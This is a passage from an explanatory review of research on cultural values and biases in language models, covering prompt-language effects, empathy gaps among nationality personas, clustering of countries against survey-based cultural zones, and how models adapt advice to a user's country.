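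One prompt used the local language and asked for the perspective of "a human". Another used the local language and named a culture, for example by asking for the perspective of an Egyptian person. A third named the culture in English, and a fourth mentioned no perspective. The study repeated every combination of model, question and country 12 times and collected 332,640 answers in total.

Naming a culture in the prompt brought the models' answers closer to the values of its people than changing the prompt's language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the culture in English. Whatever the prompt, the models stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, which belong to three different cultural zones.

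The study's review of earlier work similarly found that changing the prompt language often changed a model's answers but rarely moved them towards the values of that language's speakers.

Part of any language effect may come from differences in how the questions are translated. In the World Values Survey, one English question is whether "having casual sex" is justifiable. The official German version refers to sex with frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships, and the Arabic one to sex outside marriage. A model's answers could therefore differ between the three languages even if its position were the same in all of them.

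Refusals also make it harder to compare values across languages. When the prompt asked for a general human perspective, GPT-4 gave a usable answer 91% of the time in English but only 36% of the time in Persian. Its apparent values in the two languages therefore come from different sets of answers.

### Holistic and analytic answers

Better evidence for an effect of language comes from psychology. East Asians tend to explain behaviour by the situation and pay attention to context, a style psychologists call holistic. Westerners tend to explain behaviour by a person's character and rely on formal logic, a style called analytic.

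Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, found a similar difference within single models. They gave an early version of GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.5 the same psychological tests 100 times in Chinese and 100 times in English. Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, describes several of the tasks:

- When explaining behaviour in short stories, the models gave more weight to the situation in Chinese and to character in English.
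- Told that all things made of plants are healthy and that cigarettes are made of plants, they were more willing in English to accept that cigarettes are healthy.
- Shown pairs of circles standing for a person and a relative or colleague, they chose pairs with more overlap in Chinese.

The difference also affected advice. The models more often recommended insurance slogans about protecting the family when prompted in Chinese, and slogans about personal peace of mind when prompted in English. Adding one sentence to the English prompts, saying that the model was an average person living in China, made the answers much like those in Chinese.

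Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, tried to reproduce the findings with eight newer models, four American (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5) and four Chinese (ERNIE 4.5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-30B and Kimi K2). They wrote 30 to 60 items per experiment, whereas some of the original tasks had only four. None of their four main experiments showed an overall effect of language, although a few models differed on particular tasks.

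This refutation is weaker than it looks. Sun and Wang had to write new items because the originals were not public, and they asked the models to justify each answer. Khan and colleagues had found that asking for an explanation can greatly change a model's preferences. In the experiment on explaining behaviour, Sun and Wang also told the models, in both languages, to answer as an "average Chinese person". Lu and colleagues had found that such an instruction in English gives much the same result as a prompt in Chinese, so on their account the language effect should disappear in this experiment.

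A later study, *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), found mixed results. It gave GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 eight tasks in English and Chinese, and used the companies' image generators, DALL-E 3 and iRAG-1.0, to draw the pictures. Changing the language reproduced the human difference on eight of 18 measures, including both measures of how the models explained behaviour. But when describing a scene, the models mentioned more of its contents in English, the opposite of what people do.

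*Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports the expected pattern for a similar task, with GPT-4o writing more holistic image captions in Japanese and more analytic ones in English and Spanish.

Prompt language therefore probably affects reasoning style, at least in older GPT and ERNIE models, and the effect seems most reliable when models explain behaviour. It doesn't give them a consistent cultural outlook. Hu and colleagues also found that the country where a model was built didn't reliably predict its reasoning style, since the American model often gave answers typical of East Asians.

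### Culture or text

A model might infer the user's culture from the prompt's language and adapt to it, or it might reproduce patterns in text written in that language. These explanations often predict the same output because, for example, Dutch people write most Dutch text. Their predictions differ when the text doesn't represent the language's speakers or the particular user.

The best evidence that models adopt the values of the prompt language's culture is that telling GPT-4 in English that it lived in China had about the same effect as writing to it in Chinese. But if Chinese prompts generally led models to adopt Chinese values, they should also work about as well as naming China on survey questions. In the study of 11 languages, naming the culture worked better than prompting in its language. The gender audit is also hard to reconcile with adaptation, since the models' gaps did not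 rank in the same order as the four populations.

Much of the models' apparent cultural knowledge may be wording. Feng and colleagues collected cultural references from the models' stories and news reports, such as Thanksgiving, croissants and the Moon Festival, and trained a program to identify the language of the original text. It was right 99% of the time with the original words, 72% after translation into English and 56% after names were also removed, compared with 33% for random guessing. About a third of the program's advantage over guessing survived, so the references differed in more than wording and names. However, they appeared in only 6.6% of the texts.

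Models' tendency to reproduce their training text also explains why someone in Lisbon who asks for a story in Portuguese will probably get a Latin American character. In *StereoTales*, only 3% of the characters in Portuguese stories came from Europe. A Brazilian user might conclude from such a story that the model understands her culture, but the model has no information about where she lives.

Training text alone can't explain all of these results. Claude and DeepSeek presumably learned from much of the same Korean web text, yet their gender gaps in Korean were 2.04 and 0.26. The English stories also had more Latin American characters than North American ones, which is unlikely to be true of English text. Le Jeune and colleagues suspect that companies' later training increased the representation of Latin Americans. Such training could change a model's stereotypes in one language but not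 in another.

A direct test would use a model with public training data, such as OLMo, which Li and colleagues used to trace food and clothing. Researchers could measure a stereotype in the model's Dutch training text, survey Dutch people about the same stereotype, and look for cases where the text and the survey differ. If the model's Dutch stories matched the text rather than the survey in those cases, adaptation to Dutch culture would be the wrong explanation.

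## Whether models group countries as surveys do

If a model's biases followed the cultural zones, its Swedish and Danish personas would have similar biases, its Spanish and Polish personas would share a different set, and its Russian and Greek personas a third. Testing for such groups is harder than checking whether a model ranks countries correctly, and few researchers have tried it. The closest attempt measured a bias in how personas from 21 countries judged other people's feelings.

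### Personas judging each other's emotions

People tend to feel more empathy for members of their own group than for outsiders. *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2025) tested whether four language models from 2024 reproduce this. Each prompt told a model that it was, for example, a person from Germany. The model then read a short account by a person from another country, such as someone who felt sad after dozens of job rejections, and rated the strength of that person's emotion from 0 to 100. The 6,050 accounts, written in English by crowd workers, covered twelve emotions.

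Hou and colleagues call the persona the perceiver and the person in the account the experiencer. They paired every perceiver's country with every experiencer's country and averaged the ratings over all the events. This gives a matrix, M⁰, with a row for each perceiver and a column for each experiencer. They then standardised it:

M = (M⁰ − mean of all cells) / standard deviation of all cells

The empathy gap score compares the cells where the two people share a nationality with the cells where they don't:

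δ = average of M for the same country − average of M for different countries

Here is an invented example with three countries.

| Perceiver | German experiencer | French experiencer | Egyptian experiencer |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| French | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Egyptian | 40 | 40 | 50 |

The three same-country ratings average 63.3 and the other six average 53.3, a difference of 10 points. The standard deviation of all nine ratings is 10.5, so δ = 10 / 10.5 = 0.95.

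With the default prompt, all four models rated compatriots' emotions as stronger. Each gap was larger than those Hou and colleagues got by randomly shuffling the matrix's rows and columns. They also tried six other versions of the prompt.

| Model | Nationality gap, default prompt | Range over all seven prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.40 | 1.60 to 3.78 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 1.09 | 0.65 to 1.14 |
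| Mistral-7B | 0.72 | −0.24 to 1.40 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.33 | −0.07 to 0.50 |

These scores understate how unusual Llama-3.1-8B is, because each model's gap is measured in that model's own standard deviations. Llama-3.1-8B's standard deviation was 12.25 points, so its gap of 2.40 is about 29 points on the 100-point scale. Qwen's was 1.39 points and Mistral's 0.76, so their gaps are only about 1.5 and 0.5 points. Mistral's personas hardly distinguished between compatriots and foreigners.

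People prefer compatriots to foreigners about equally strongly across cultures, so even finding this preference in every persona wouldn't connect the bias with culture. Any cultural groups would have to appear in how personas rate different kinds of foreigner.

### The plot of 21 countries

To look for such groups, Hou and colleagues plotted each persona's row of the Llama-3.1-8B matrix as a point on a plane, coloured by zone on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Each row lists the persona's ratings of how strongly people from each country felt. English-speaking, Protestant European and Catholic European countries were close together. Latin American and African-Islamic countries were usually farther away, with Orthodox and Confucian countries in between. They conclude that the ratings capture some of the cultural context of nations.

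Germany is the only country in the plot from Protestant Europe, and France the only one from Catholic Europe, so the plot can't show whether the model groups the countries within either zone together. The two countries are also in the same part of the plot, so there is no sign that the model separated the zones. The Confucian zone has only China and Japan, and the Orthodox zone only Russia and Ukraine.

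The Ukrainian persona's ratings of Russians also fit cultural zones poorly. Although the two countries share an Orthodox heritage, the persona gave especially low ratings to Russians' emotions. The Palestinian persona gave its lowest ratings to Israelis' emotions. Hou and colleagues attribute both results to wars and conflicts.

A simpler explanation for the Western cluster is that some personas give lower ratings overall. In the invented example, the German, French and Egyptian personas each favour only their compatriots, by 10 points. The German and French rows are 14 apart, while the Egyptian row is 37 from each of them. Germany and France would appear together on a plot only because the Egyptian persona rates everyone 20 points lower. If we subtract each persona's average from its row, all three distances become 14 and the group disappears.

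Something like this may have happened in the real matrix. Its first rows are for a persona of no stated nationality, then the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany and France. The highest ratings were in the first few rows, and the Palestinian persona gave low ratings overall. So the plot could partly show which personas Llama-3.1-8B portrays as more responsive to anyone's feelings. Low generosity in Romano and colleagues' game could mislead in the same way.

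The plotting method adds another difficulty. Hou and colleagues used t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which draws data with many dimensions on a flat surface. It gives each pair of points a weight that depends on their original distance d:

weight ∝ exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The method then arranges the points so that pairs with large weights end up close together. If σ = 1, two countries one unit apart have a weight of 0.61. At four units the weight is 0.0003, and at eight it has 13 zeros after the decimal point. The last two weights are practically zero, so they do little to make t-SNE draw the eight-unit gap twice as wide as the four-unit gap.

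The method shows a point's nearest neighbours well but is unreliable for judging how far apart groups are. The claim that Orthodox and Confucian countries lie between the West and the rest depends on those distances, so it is the least secure part of the result. The picture can also change with the method's settings and random starting point, particularly with so few countries.

Hou and colleagues plotted only the model with the strongest bias, and only with the default prompt. They didn't calculate how well the model's groups matched the zones or compare the distances with those in the World Values Survey. The plot is therefore weak evidence that models' biases follow the zones, though it is a reason to run a proper test.

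### Measuring agreement between two groupings

The adjusted Rand index replaces looking at a plot with counting pairs. For every pair of countries, each grouping puts the two countries either together or apart. The index uses the number of pairs that are together in both groupings and corrects for how many would be together by chance:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

- S is the number of pairs that are together in both groupings.
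- E is the number expected by chance, which is the number of pairs together in the first grouping times the number together in the second, divided by the number of all pairs.
- M is the average of the numbers of pairs together in the two groupings.

For example, Sweden and Germany are in the Protestant Europe zone, France and Spain are in Catholic Europe, and China and Japan are in the Confucian zone. If a model puts the four European countries in one group and China and Japan in another, then of the 15 possible pairs of countries, three share a zone and seven share a model group, including all three that share a zone. So S = 3, E = 3 × 7 / 15 = 1.4 and M = (3 + 7) / 2 = 5. The index is (3 − 1.4) / (5 − 1.4) = 0.44.

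Now suppose the model puts Sweden, France and China in one group and Germany, Spain and Japan in the other. It separates every pair from the same zone, so S = 0. It puts six pairs together, which gives E = 1.2 and M = 4.5, and the index is −0.36. The correction matters because both groupings still keep the same six of the 15 pairs apart, so a plain percentage of agreement would be 40% even though the model split every zone.

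In the example, a model that can't distinguish Protestant from Catholic countries at all still gets a respectable score of 0.44, because it gets the Confucian countries right.

### Country groups from moral judgements

*LLMs as mirrors of societal moral standards* (Meijer, Mohammadi and Bagheri, 2024) used this index to compare groups of countries based on models' moral judgements with groups based on surveys. The models were GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large, OPT-125M, a small version of BLOOM and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. All are very small by the standards of 2026, and most had not been trained to follow instructions.

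The models didn't answer questions. Meijer and colleagues calculated how probable each model found pairs of opposite sentences, such as one stating that divorce is right in Egypt and one stating that it is wrong there:

moral score = log P(approving sentence) − log P(disapproving sentence)

If the approving sentence is twice as probable as the disapproving one, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. A country's score on a topic is the average over five pairs of phrases, such as "ethical" and "unethical", and two sentence patterns. Each country has a list of scores on 19 topics from the World Values Survey and eight from a 2013 Pew Research Center survey.

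They then sorted the countries with k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of groups so that each point is close to its group's centre. They chose the number of groups that best fit the survey answers and used the same number for the models. They then compared the models' groups with the groups from the survey answers, not with the zones. The table shows the adjusted Rand index with all topics included.

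| Model | World Values Survey, 55 countries | Pew, 39 countries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | −0.012 | 0.087 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.028 | 0.129 |
| OPT-125M | −0.073 | 0.129 |
| BLOOM | 0.015 | 0.008 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.291 | −0.019 |

Qwen's 0.291 is the only score that looks like real agreement, but its other scores don't support it. Qwen scored −0.014 on the topics where countries differ most, such as homosexuality and sex before marriage, and −0.005 on those where they differ least. With Pew's data, it did no better than chance. Meijer and colleagues report 30 scores, covering five models, two surveys and three sets of topics, with a median below 0.01. One high score among 30 isn't surprising.

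These models' scores varied little between countries, so the method had little information for grouping them. On a scale from −1 to 1, the variance between countries was 0.075 in the World Values Survey but only 0.021 for Qwen and 0.004 for BLOOM. K-means always returns the number of groups requested, so if a model gives nearly every country the same score, the groups mostly reflect noise. When Meijer and colleagues asked the models more directly whether people in two countries judge a topic similarly, the models' answers were right about half the time, as expected from guessing.

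The survey groups may contain errors too. The scale runs from 1 to 10, but Meijer and colleagues replaced missing answers with 0 before averaging. If a tenth of a country's respondents skip a question and the rest average 5, the country scores 4.5. Countries where many people skip questions about sex would therefore seem more disapproving than they are.

*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) has the same models and cluster scores as the other paper, so the two papers report a single experiment and neither replicates the other.

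In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) went on to test larger models. GPT-4o's moral scores correlated at 0.50 with the World Values Survey and 0.62 with Pew, while Llama 3.3 70B's correlated with neither. In their method section they proposed comparing country groups again, but in the results they grouped the models instead of the countries.

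The correlations can't show whether models group countries as surveys do, because they pool all countries and topics, as Wang's overall correlation did. If a model reflected only that people nearly everywhere consider stealing worse than divorce, its scores would correlate positively with the surveys but wouldn't group countries at all.

### Languages and Huntington's civilizations

The newest test, *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), groups languages instead of countries. It covers 11 models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 Fast, Command A, Aya Expanse 32B, Mistral Small, Mistral Large, Kimi K2, Qwen Plus and Solar Pro 3. Each model wrote passages on 14 political topics, such as immigration and public transport, in 16 languages. For each topic and language, it wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten in response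 to a neutral request.

Amayuelas and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the two sets of one-sided passages and used it to score each neutral passage from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). The average score is the model's neutral point for that topic and language. Both ends of the scale come from the model's own passages in the same language, so the measure doesn't depend on anyone's definition of left and right.

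The neutral points differed between languages consistently across models. The average pattern of ten models predicted the eleventh's with a typical correlation of 0.61. Prompt language accounted for about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. But systematic variation was only 12% of the total, and most of the rest came from differences in prompt wording.

To see whether these differences were cultural, Amayuelas and colleagues grouped the languages by their neutral points on the 14 topics. They compared the groups with the civilizations that the political scientist Samuel Huntington described in 1996: Western, Orthodox, Islamic, Sinic (Chinese), Japanese, Hindu, African, Latin American and Buddhist. Because the comparison involves many debatable choices, they ran 330 versions. The adjusted Rand index had a median of 0.03 and ranged from −0.05 to 0.26. Only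 4.8% of the versions scored above 0.2, and Huntington's standard scheme scored 0.02.

The strongest links were between languages from different civilizations. The table shows some of these, along with the pairs most relevant to the zones on the Inglehart–Welzel map. The correlations for Chinese and Japanese, French and German, French and Spanish, and Greek and Russian are calculated from the neutral points that Amayuelas and colleagues published.

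| Languages | Zones of the home countries | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish and Russian | Catholic Europe, Orthodox Europe | 0.67 |
| German and Portuguese | Protestant Europe, Catholic Europe | 0.57 |
| Greek and Chinese | Orthodox Europe, Confucian | 0.39 |
| Chinese and Japanese | Both Confucian | 0.35 |
| French and German | Catholic Europe, Protestant Europe | 0.33 |
| French and Spanish | Both Catholic Europe | −0.01 |
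| Greek and Russian | Both Orthodox Europe | −0.05 |

The Catholic and Orthodox pairs have nothing in common here, and French is closer to German than to Spanish. Chinese and Japanese are somewhat alike, but no more than Greek and Chinese are.

These correlations are too uncertain to support conclusions about Spaniards and Russians. Sixteen languages form 120 pairs, and each correlation uses only 14 topics. If the languages were all unrelated, the highest of the 120 correlations would still be about 0.65. The low scores for the Catholic and Orthodox pairs are just as uncertain.

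The comparison with Huntington's scheme also had little chance of finding agreement. If Spanish and Portuguese count as Latin American and Vietnamese as Sinic, only nine of the 120 language pairs fall in the same group. Japanese, Hindi, Swahili and Thai are each alone in their group. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that 16 languages are too few to distinguish weak agreement from none.

They also compared the neutral points with answers to the World Values Survey. For each of 11 topics, they averaged the answers to the relevant questions over the countries where people speak each language. None of the correlations was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. A weak result is to be expected even if the models had learned the survey results well, because a neutral point isn't an opinion. It can move when a model's arguments against gender policies are more extreme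 in Arabic than in English, even if the neutral passages don't change.

### Closer matches in newer models

Two studies from autumn 2026 give more support to the idea that models have learned how countries' values relate to each other. Both name the country in the prompt.

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, examined the models' internal workings instead of their answers. While a model reads a prompt, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. They recorded these numbers just before the model began to answer questions about everyday behaviour, such as what a host in Indonesia should do with a wrapped present. They then averaged the numbers for each country and measured the distances between these averages.

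For the 43 countries that the World Values Survey covers, these distances correlated with the survey's distances at 0.34 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.28 in Gemma-3-12B and 0.52 in Qwen-3.5-27B, the newest and largest of the three models. Grouping countries by these distances would presumably reproduce some of the survey's groups, but far from all of them.

Some of this match may come from the questions themselves. Arif and colleagues wrote each country's questions from a description of its customs. If the descriptions of Egypt and Pakistan both mention prayer, the two countries' questions will be similar, and the model's numbers could be similar for that reason alone. Asking identical questions about every country would remove this problem.

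The other study, *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026), asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash how the people of 40 countries would answer the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. The models estimated what share of the population would choose each option, rather than playing a person, and Daryani and colleagues averaged ten estimates per question. The models generally placed countries close to their most recent surveyed positions, although their picture of a country tended to be several years out of date.

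If the models place every country near its real position, their groups will be nearly right too. So these models can probably group nations by their stated values much better than GPT-2 could. But they may have memorised the published results. Also, Poles' answers to ten questions about God, happiness and petitions don't show what Poles think of Germans.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement depends on which grouping of countries is used to judge the models. Huntington's Western civilization includes the English-speaking, Protestant and most of the Catholic countries that the Inglehart–Welzel map separates. The cluster of Western countries in Hou and colleagues' plot therefore matches his scheme but fails to separate three of the map's zones. A model that groups Japanese with Chinese agrees with the map but not with Huntington. In people's own answers, Vietnam is closer to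 China than Japan is, so a model that learned from those answers might put Japan and China in different groups. That would lower its score under the map's zones but not under Huntington's scheme.

Results also depend on whether a prompt names a country or is only written in its language. Naming the country changes models' stated values more, and a language such as Spanish is spoken in several of the map's cultural zones. Cultural groups should therefore be weaker in Amayuelas and colleagues' data than in a study with personas. Languages can also form groups that differ from the map's. In *StereoTales*, for example, French, Italian and Dutch formed a block that crossed the map's line between Protestant and Catholic Europe.

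The models also differ in size and age. The near-zero scores for moral judgements come from models with under a billion parameters, so they are very weak evidence about GPT-5.5. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest empathy gap, while the 70-billion-parameter version had almost none. Larger models may know more about countries' values but show less bias between nationalities, which would leave less bias to group countries by.

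The most important difference is between values and biases. The better matches in 2026 concern customs and stated values, which people describe at length in books, news articles and survey reports. Only Hou and colleagues compared a social bias with the zones. They had no data on how people in the 21 countries would do the same task, so even a perfect match with the zones would not have shown whether the model's biases resembled people's.

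### A test that could settle it

A decisive test needs enough countries in each zone. Six each from Protestant Europe, Catholic Europe, Orthodox Europe and the Confucian zone would give 24 countries and 276 pairs, 60 of them within a zone. Six is about the maximum for the Confucian zone, and reaching it would mean including Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan as well as China, Japan and South Korea.

The test also needs data from people. Several hundred respondents in each country would rate the emotions in a set of short accounts, with the narrator's nationality varied at random, and answer questions about other biases, such as stereotypes about women and maths. Current models would do the same tasks in several wordings, both by playing a person from each country and by predicting how people there would respond. With 200 accounts, the emotion task takes 24 × 24 × 200 = 115,200 ratings per model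 and wording, far fewer than Hou and colleagues ran.

Before comparing countries, researchers should subtract each persona's average rating and leave out its ratings of compatriots. Otherwise they would again risk grouping countries by how generously their personas rate everyone. They could then calculate how far apart each pair of countries is in the model's biases, in people's biases and in people's values. Comparing these distances directly across all 276 pairs would avoid the distortions of a plot. Researchers should also consider geographic distance, differences in income and family relationships between languages as rival explanations.

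Researchers should use the same method to group countries by the model's biases and by people's survey answers, then calculate the adjusted Rand index between the two groupings. They should also estimate how high a score is possible by dividing the human respondents into two random halves and comparing the groupings from each half. If those agree at only 0.6, it would be unreasonable to expect a model to reach 0.9.

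Assigning each country to the zone with the nearest centre is not enough to show that a model groups countries as surveys do. *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Eren, Brennen and colleagues, 2026) used the same method on personas that had an occupation but no nationality, with each zone's centre defined as the average position of its countries on the map. Averaged over Llama 3.3, Llama 4, Gemma 3 and two sizes of GPT-OSS, accountants and cybersecurity staff moved towards the Confucian centre, therapists and designers were near Protestant Europe, and theologians were closest to the English-speaking zone. The zone label shows only where a persona falls on two axes and doesn't make an accountant persona Confucian in any useful sense.

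The split between Protestant and Catholic Europe needs its own test, because a model that merged these two zones and got the other two right would still have an adjusted Rand index of 0.68 with 24 countries, which most readers would take for success. Researchers could measure how much closer countries are to others in their own zone than to those in the other, then repeat the calculation for all 462 ways of dividing the 12 countries into two groups of six. If the real division separates the countries most clearly, the probability of that happening by chance is about 0.002.

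The three sets of distances would also help explain a positive result. If the model's biases matched people's biases better than people's values, the model would probably have learned something about the biases themselves. If they matched values better, the model may be inferring prejudice from a country's general reputation, in which case it could reproduce the zones and still misrepresent the people in them.

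## Adapting answers to a user's culture

When a user mentions living in Lagos but doesn't ask the chatbot to imitate a Nigerian, it could adapt its advice to Nigerian values, change only its tone, or answer as it would anyone else. Two studies from spring 2026 tested what models do and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

### Claude's survey answers and its constitution

Anthropic trains Claude partly on a written set of principles, its constitution. Claude judges and revises its own answers by these principles, which reduces the need for human ratings. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) asked whether this training gives Claude the values of a particular culture.

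Pourdavood chose 55 World Values Survey questions on which countries differ most and asked Claude Sonnet 4 each one five times. Claude's answers correlated most strongly with average answers in Germany (0.861), the Netherlands (0.846) and New Zealand (0.844). The United States came 14th of 89 countries, at 0.769, and Libya came last, at 0.284. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, gave nearly the same answers as Sonnet.

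Claude's position was outside the range of the 90 national averages on 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers. The table shows four of these 31 questions.

| Question | Scale | Claude's answer | Range of national averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality is justifiable | 1 (never) to 10 (always) | 10 | 1.12 to 9.02 |
| The death penalty is justifiable | 1 (never) to 10 (always) | 1 | 1.67 to 7.18 |
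| Men make better political leaders | 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree) | 4 | 1.73 to 3.69 |
| Would not want drug addicts as neighbours | 1 (yes) or 2 (no) | 2 | 1.01 to 1.64 |

Pourdavood concludes that Claude takes positions that no human population holds. That is true of national averages, but it makes Claude sound more unusual than it is. A country can average 9.02 on a ten-point scale only if some of its people answer 10, as Claude did. On the question about drug addicts, every possible answer is outside the range of national averages, so any respondent would count as more extreme than every country. A better test would count how many respondents give as many extreme answers as Claude does.

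The constitution's effect on Claude's values is also uncertain. Anthropic's first version was a list of short rules that drew on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and rules from the AI company DeepMind, according to *Living constitutions* (2026). One rule, listed in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025), was to choose the response least likely to offend people from a "less industrialized, rich, or capitalistic nation or culture". If the rules shaped Claude's values, this one was not enough to move them away from northern Europe's.

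Pourdavood could not compare Claude with a version trained without a constitution, and acknowledges that the training text or people's ratings could be responsible. Models from OpenAI and several Chinese companies also lean towards self-expression, so Anthropic's constitution can't be the only cause. The study tested a May 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's new constitution, published in January 2026, relies more on broad values and judgement than on fixed rules, so the results may not apply to newer models.

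### Advice to users in twelve countries

Pourdavood also rewrote each survey question as a request for advice. The question about homosexuality became a message from a parent in a traditional family whose 19-year-old son had just said he was gay. Claude answered each request once with no country mentioned and once for each of 12 countries, with a sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt" added to the request. A separate copy of Claude Sonnet 4 then rated the view implied by each answer on the survey's scale. A human rater's scores for a sample of 40 answers were close to the model's.

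Naming a country shifted the advice by only 0.108 standard deviations on average, and no country had a statistically significant effect. The average could understate the change, because shifts in opposite directions on the survey's scales would partly cancel out. For example, advice closer to a conservative country's values might score lower on homosexuality but higher on the death penalty.

Counting the individual changes avoids this problem. Pourdavood had survey data for 545 pairs of question and country, and in 75% of them the country did not change the view implied by the advice. That view moved towards the country's real values in 83 pairs and away from them in 55, a net gain of only 28 pairs, or about 5% of the total.

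Pourdavood describes Claude as adapting the rhetoric of its answers to a user's culture, but not their substance. But even the rhetoric changed little. Claude presented several views and leaned towards one in 61% of answers, gave a direct recommendation in 30%, and left the matter to the user's culture or values in 3.5%. These proportions were much the same for Egypt and Nigeria as for Sweden and Germany. Claude was most direct on gender and family, where it recommended one course of action in 80% of answers.

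### An audit with the opposite result

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, found that naming the user's country had a large effect on the models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered ten dilemmas, such as whether an eldest child should take a job abroad when ageing parents need support. The prompts were in English or a local language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist).

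English prompts that named no country received an average rating of 4.23, compared with 3.71 for those that named one of nine countries. Naming a country lowered the rating by 1.21 standard deviations for Gemini, 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.55 for Claude. Claude's 95% interval ran from a drop of 1.35 to a rise of 0.13, so naming a country may have made no difference for Claude.

Jeripity Venkata also compared the ratings with the World Values Survey. On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the local values recorded in the survey. The gap was 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. For Japan, the advice was 0.43 points less individualist, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes.

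These comparisons are unreliable because four of the five survey codes behind them belong to different questions in the World Values Survey questionnaire.

| Code | Subject according to the audit | Subject in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Q71 | Deference to authority | Confidence in the government |
| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good |
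| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives |
| Q6 | Religion | Importance of religion |

The error seems to go beyond the labels. On Q71, the audit gives China the lowest possible benchmark (1.00) and Mexico the highest (5.00). China's figure fits the very high trust in institutions that Chinese people report, which suggests that the audit did use answers about confidence in the government.

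Another problem with the result for Japan is that its benchmark is 5.00, the highest rating that advice could receive, for four of the ten dilemmas. On those dilemmas, any advice to Japanese users rated below 5 counted as too collectivist, and none could count as too individualist.

The ratings don't depend on these benchmarks, so they can still show how the models treated different countries. The table compares the ratings for English prompts with the Hofstede individualism scores given earlier for five of the countries.

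| Country named | Hofstede individualism | Individualism of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| India | 48 | 3.05 |
| Japan | 46 | 3.50 |
| Russia | 39 | 3.85 |
| Brazil | 38 | 4.02 |
| Nigeria | 30 | 3.78 |

India and Japan have the highest individualism scores of the five countries, but their users received the least individualist advice. Five countries and ten dilemmas are too few for a firm conclusion, but the models seem to have adapted their advice to these countries' reputations more than to their scores.

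### Why the two studies disagree

Pourdavood's judge saw the survey question and Claude's answer, but not the user's message or country. Jeripity Venkata's prompt to the judges, by contrast, stated where the user came from, which could lead a judge to rate the same advice as more collectivist for an Indian than for an American.

The audit includes an accidental check on whether the judges' prompt alone changes the ratings. English counts as Nigeria's local language, so the models received identical English prompts, with no country named, for American and Nigerian users. The average rating was 4.23 when the judges' prompt described the user as American and 4.17 when it said Nigerian. Adding "I am from Nigeria" to the user's message lowered the rating to about 3.78. The judges' prompt named Nigeria with or without that sentence, so the drop of about 0.4 probably reflects a real change in the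 advice. The audit has no such check for India, where the apparent effect was much larger.

The studies also measured different things. Suppose a model first tells the eldest child, "Take the job, because it's your life." When told that the user is Indian, it says, "Take the job, but first agree with your siblings on who will look after your parents." Both answers recommend taking the job, but the second is more collectivist in its tone and attention to family. Jeripity Venkata's scale would probably register the change, but Pourdavood's judge might not have noticed it when looking for a position on one survey question.

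The wording of the prompts may also matter. "I'm writing to you from India" gives a location and could come from a visitor, while "I am from India" describes the user's identity. The studies also tested different models. Anthropic was the only developer with models in both, and the audit's effect was smallest for Claude and compatible with zero.

The results therefore conflict less than their summaries suggest. Naming a country probably changes how much weight some models, especially Gemini, give to the family in their advice, and seldom changes Claude's position on the underlying moral question. Jeripity Venkata has published the 840 answers, so researchers could test this by having people rate them without knowing the users' countries.

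### Instructions, fine-tuning and steering

Developers who want a model to adapt more to a user's culture can tell it about the user's country, train it further, or alter its internal workings while it runs.

The simplest method is to name a country in the instructions, which Tao and colleagues found usually brings the values of OpenAI's models closer to that country's. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, tested whether more detail helps. They gave small versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, with three or four billion parameters, either a short instruction ("You are a person living in Denmark") or a profile based on the country's average survey answers. The models then chose between two options in everyday dilemmas, such as whether to support replacing religious holidays at work with elective ones.

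The detailed profile worked better than the short instruction, especially for Vietnam and India, though neither method reliably improved Llama's answers. But the profile practically gave the models the survey results, so its success shows that a model can apply a description of a country's values but doesn't show that the model had already learned them.

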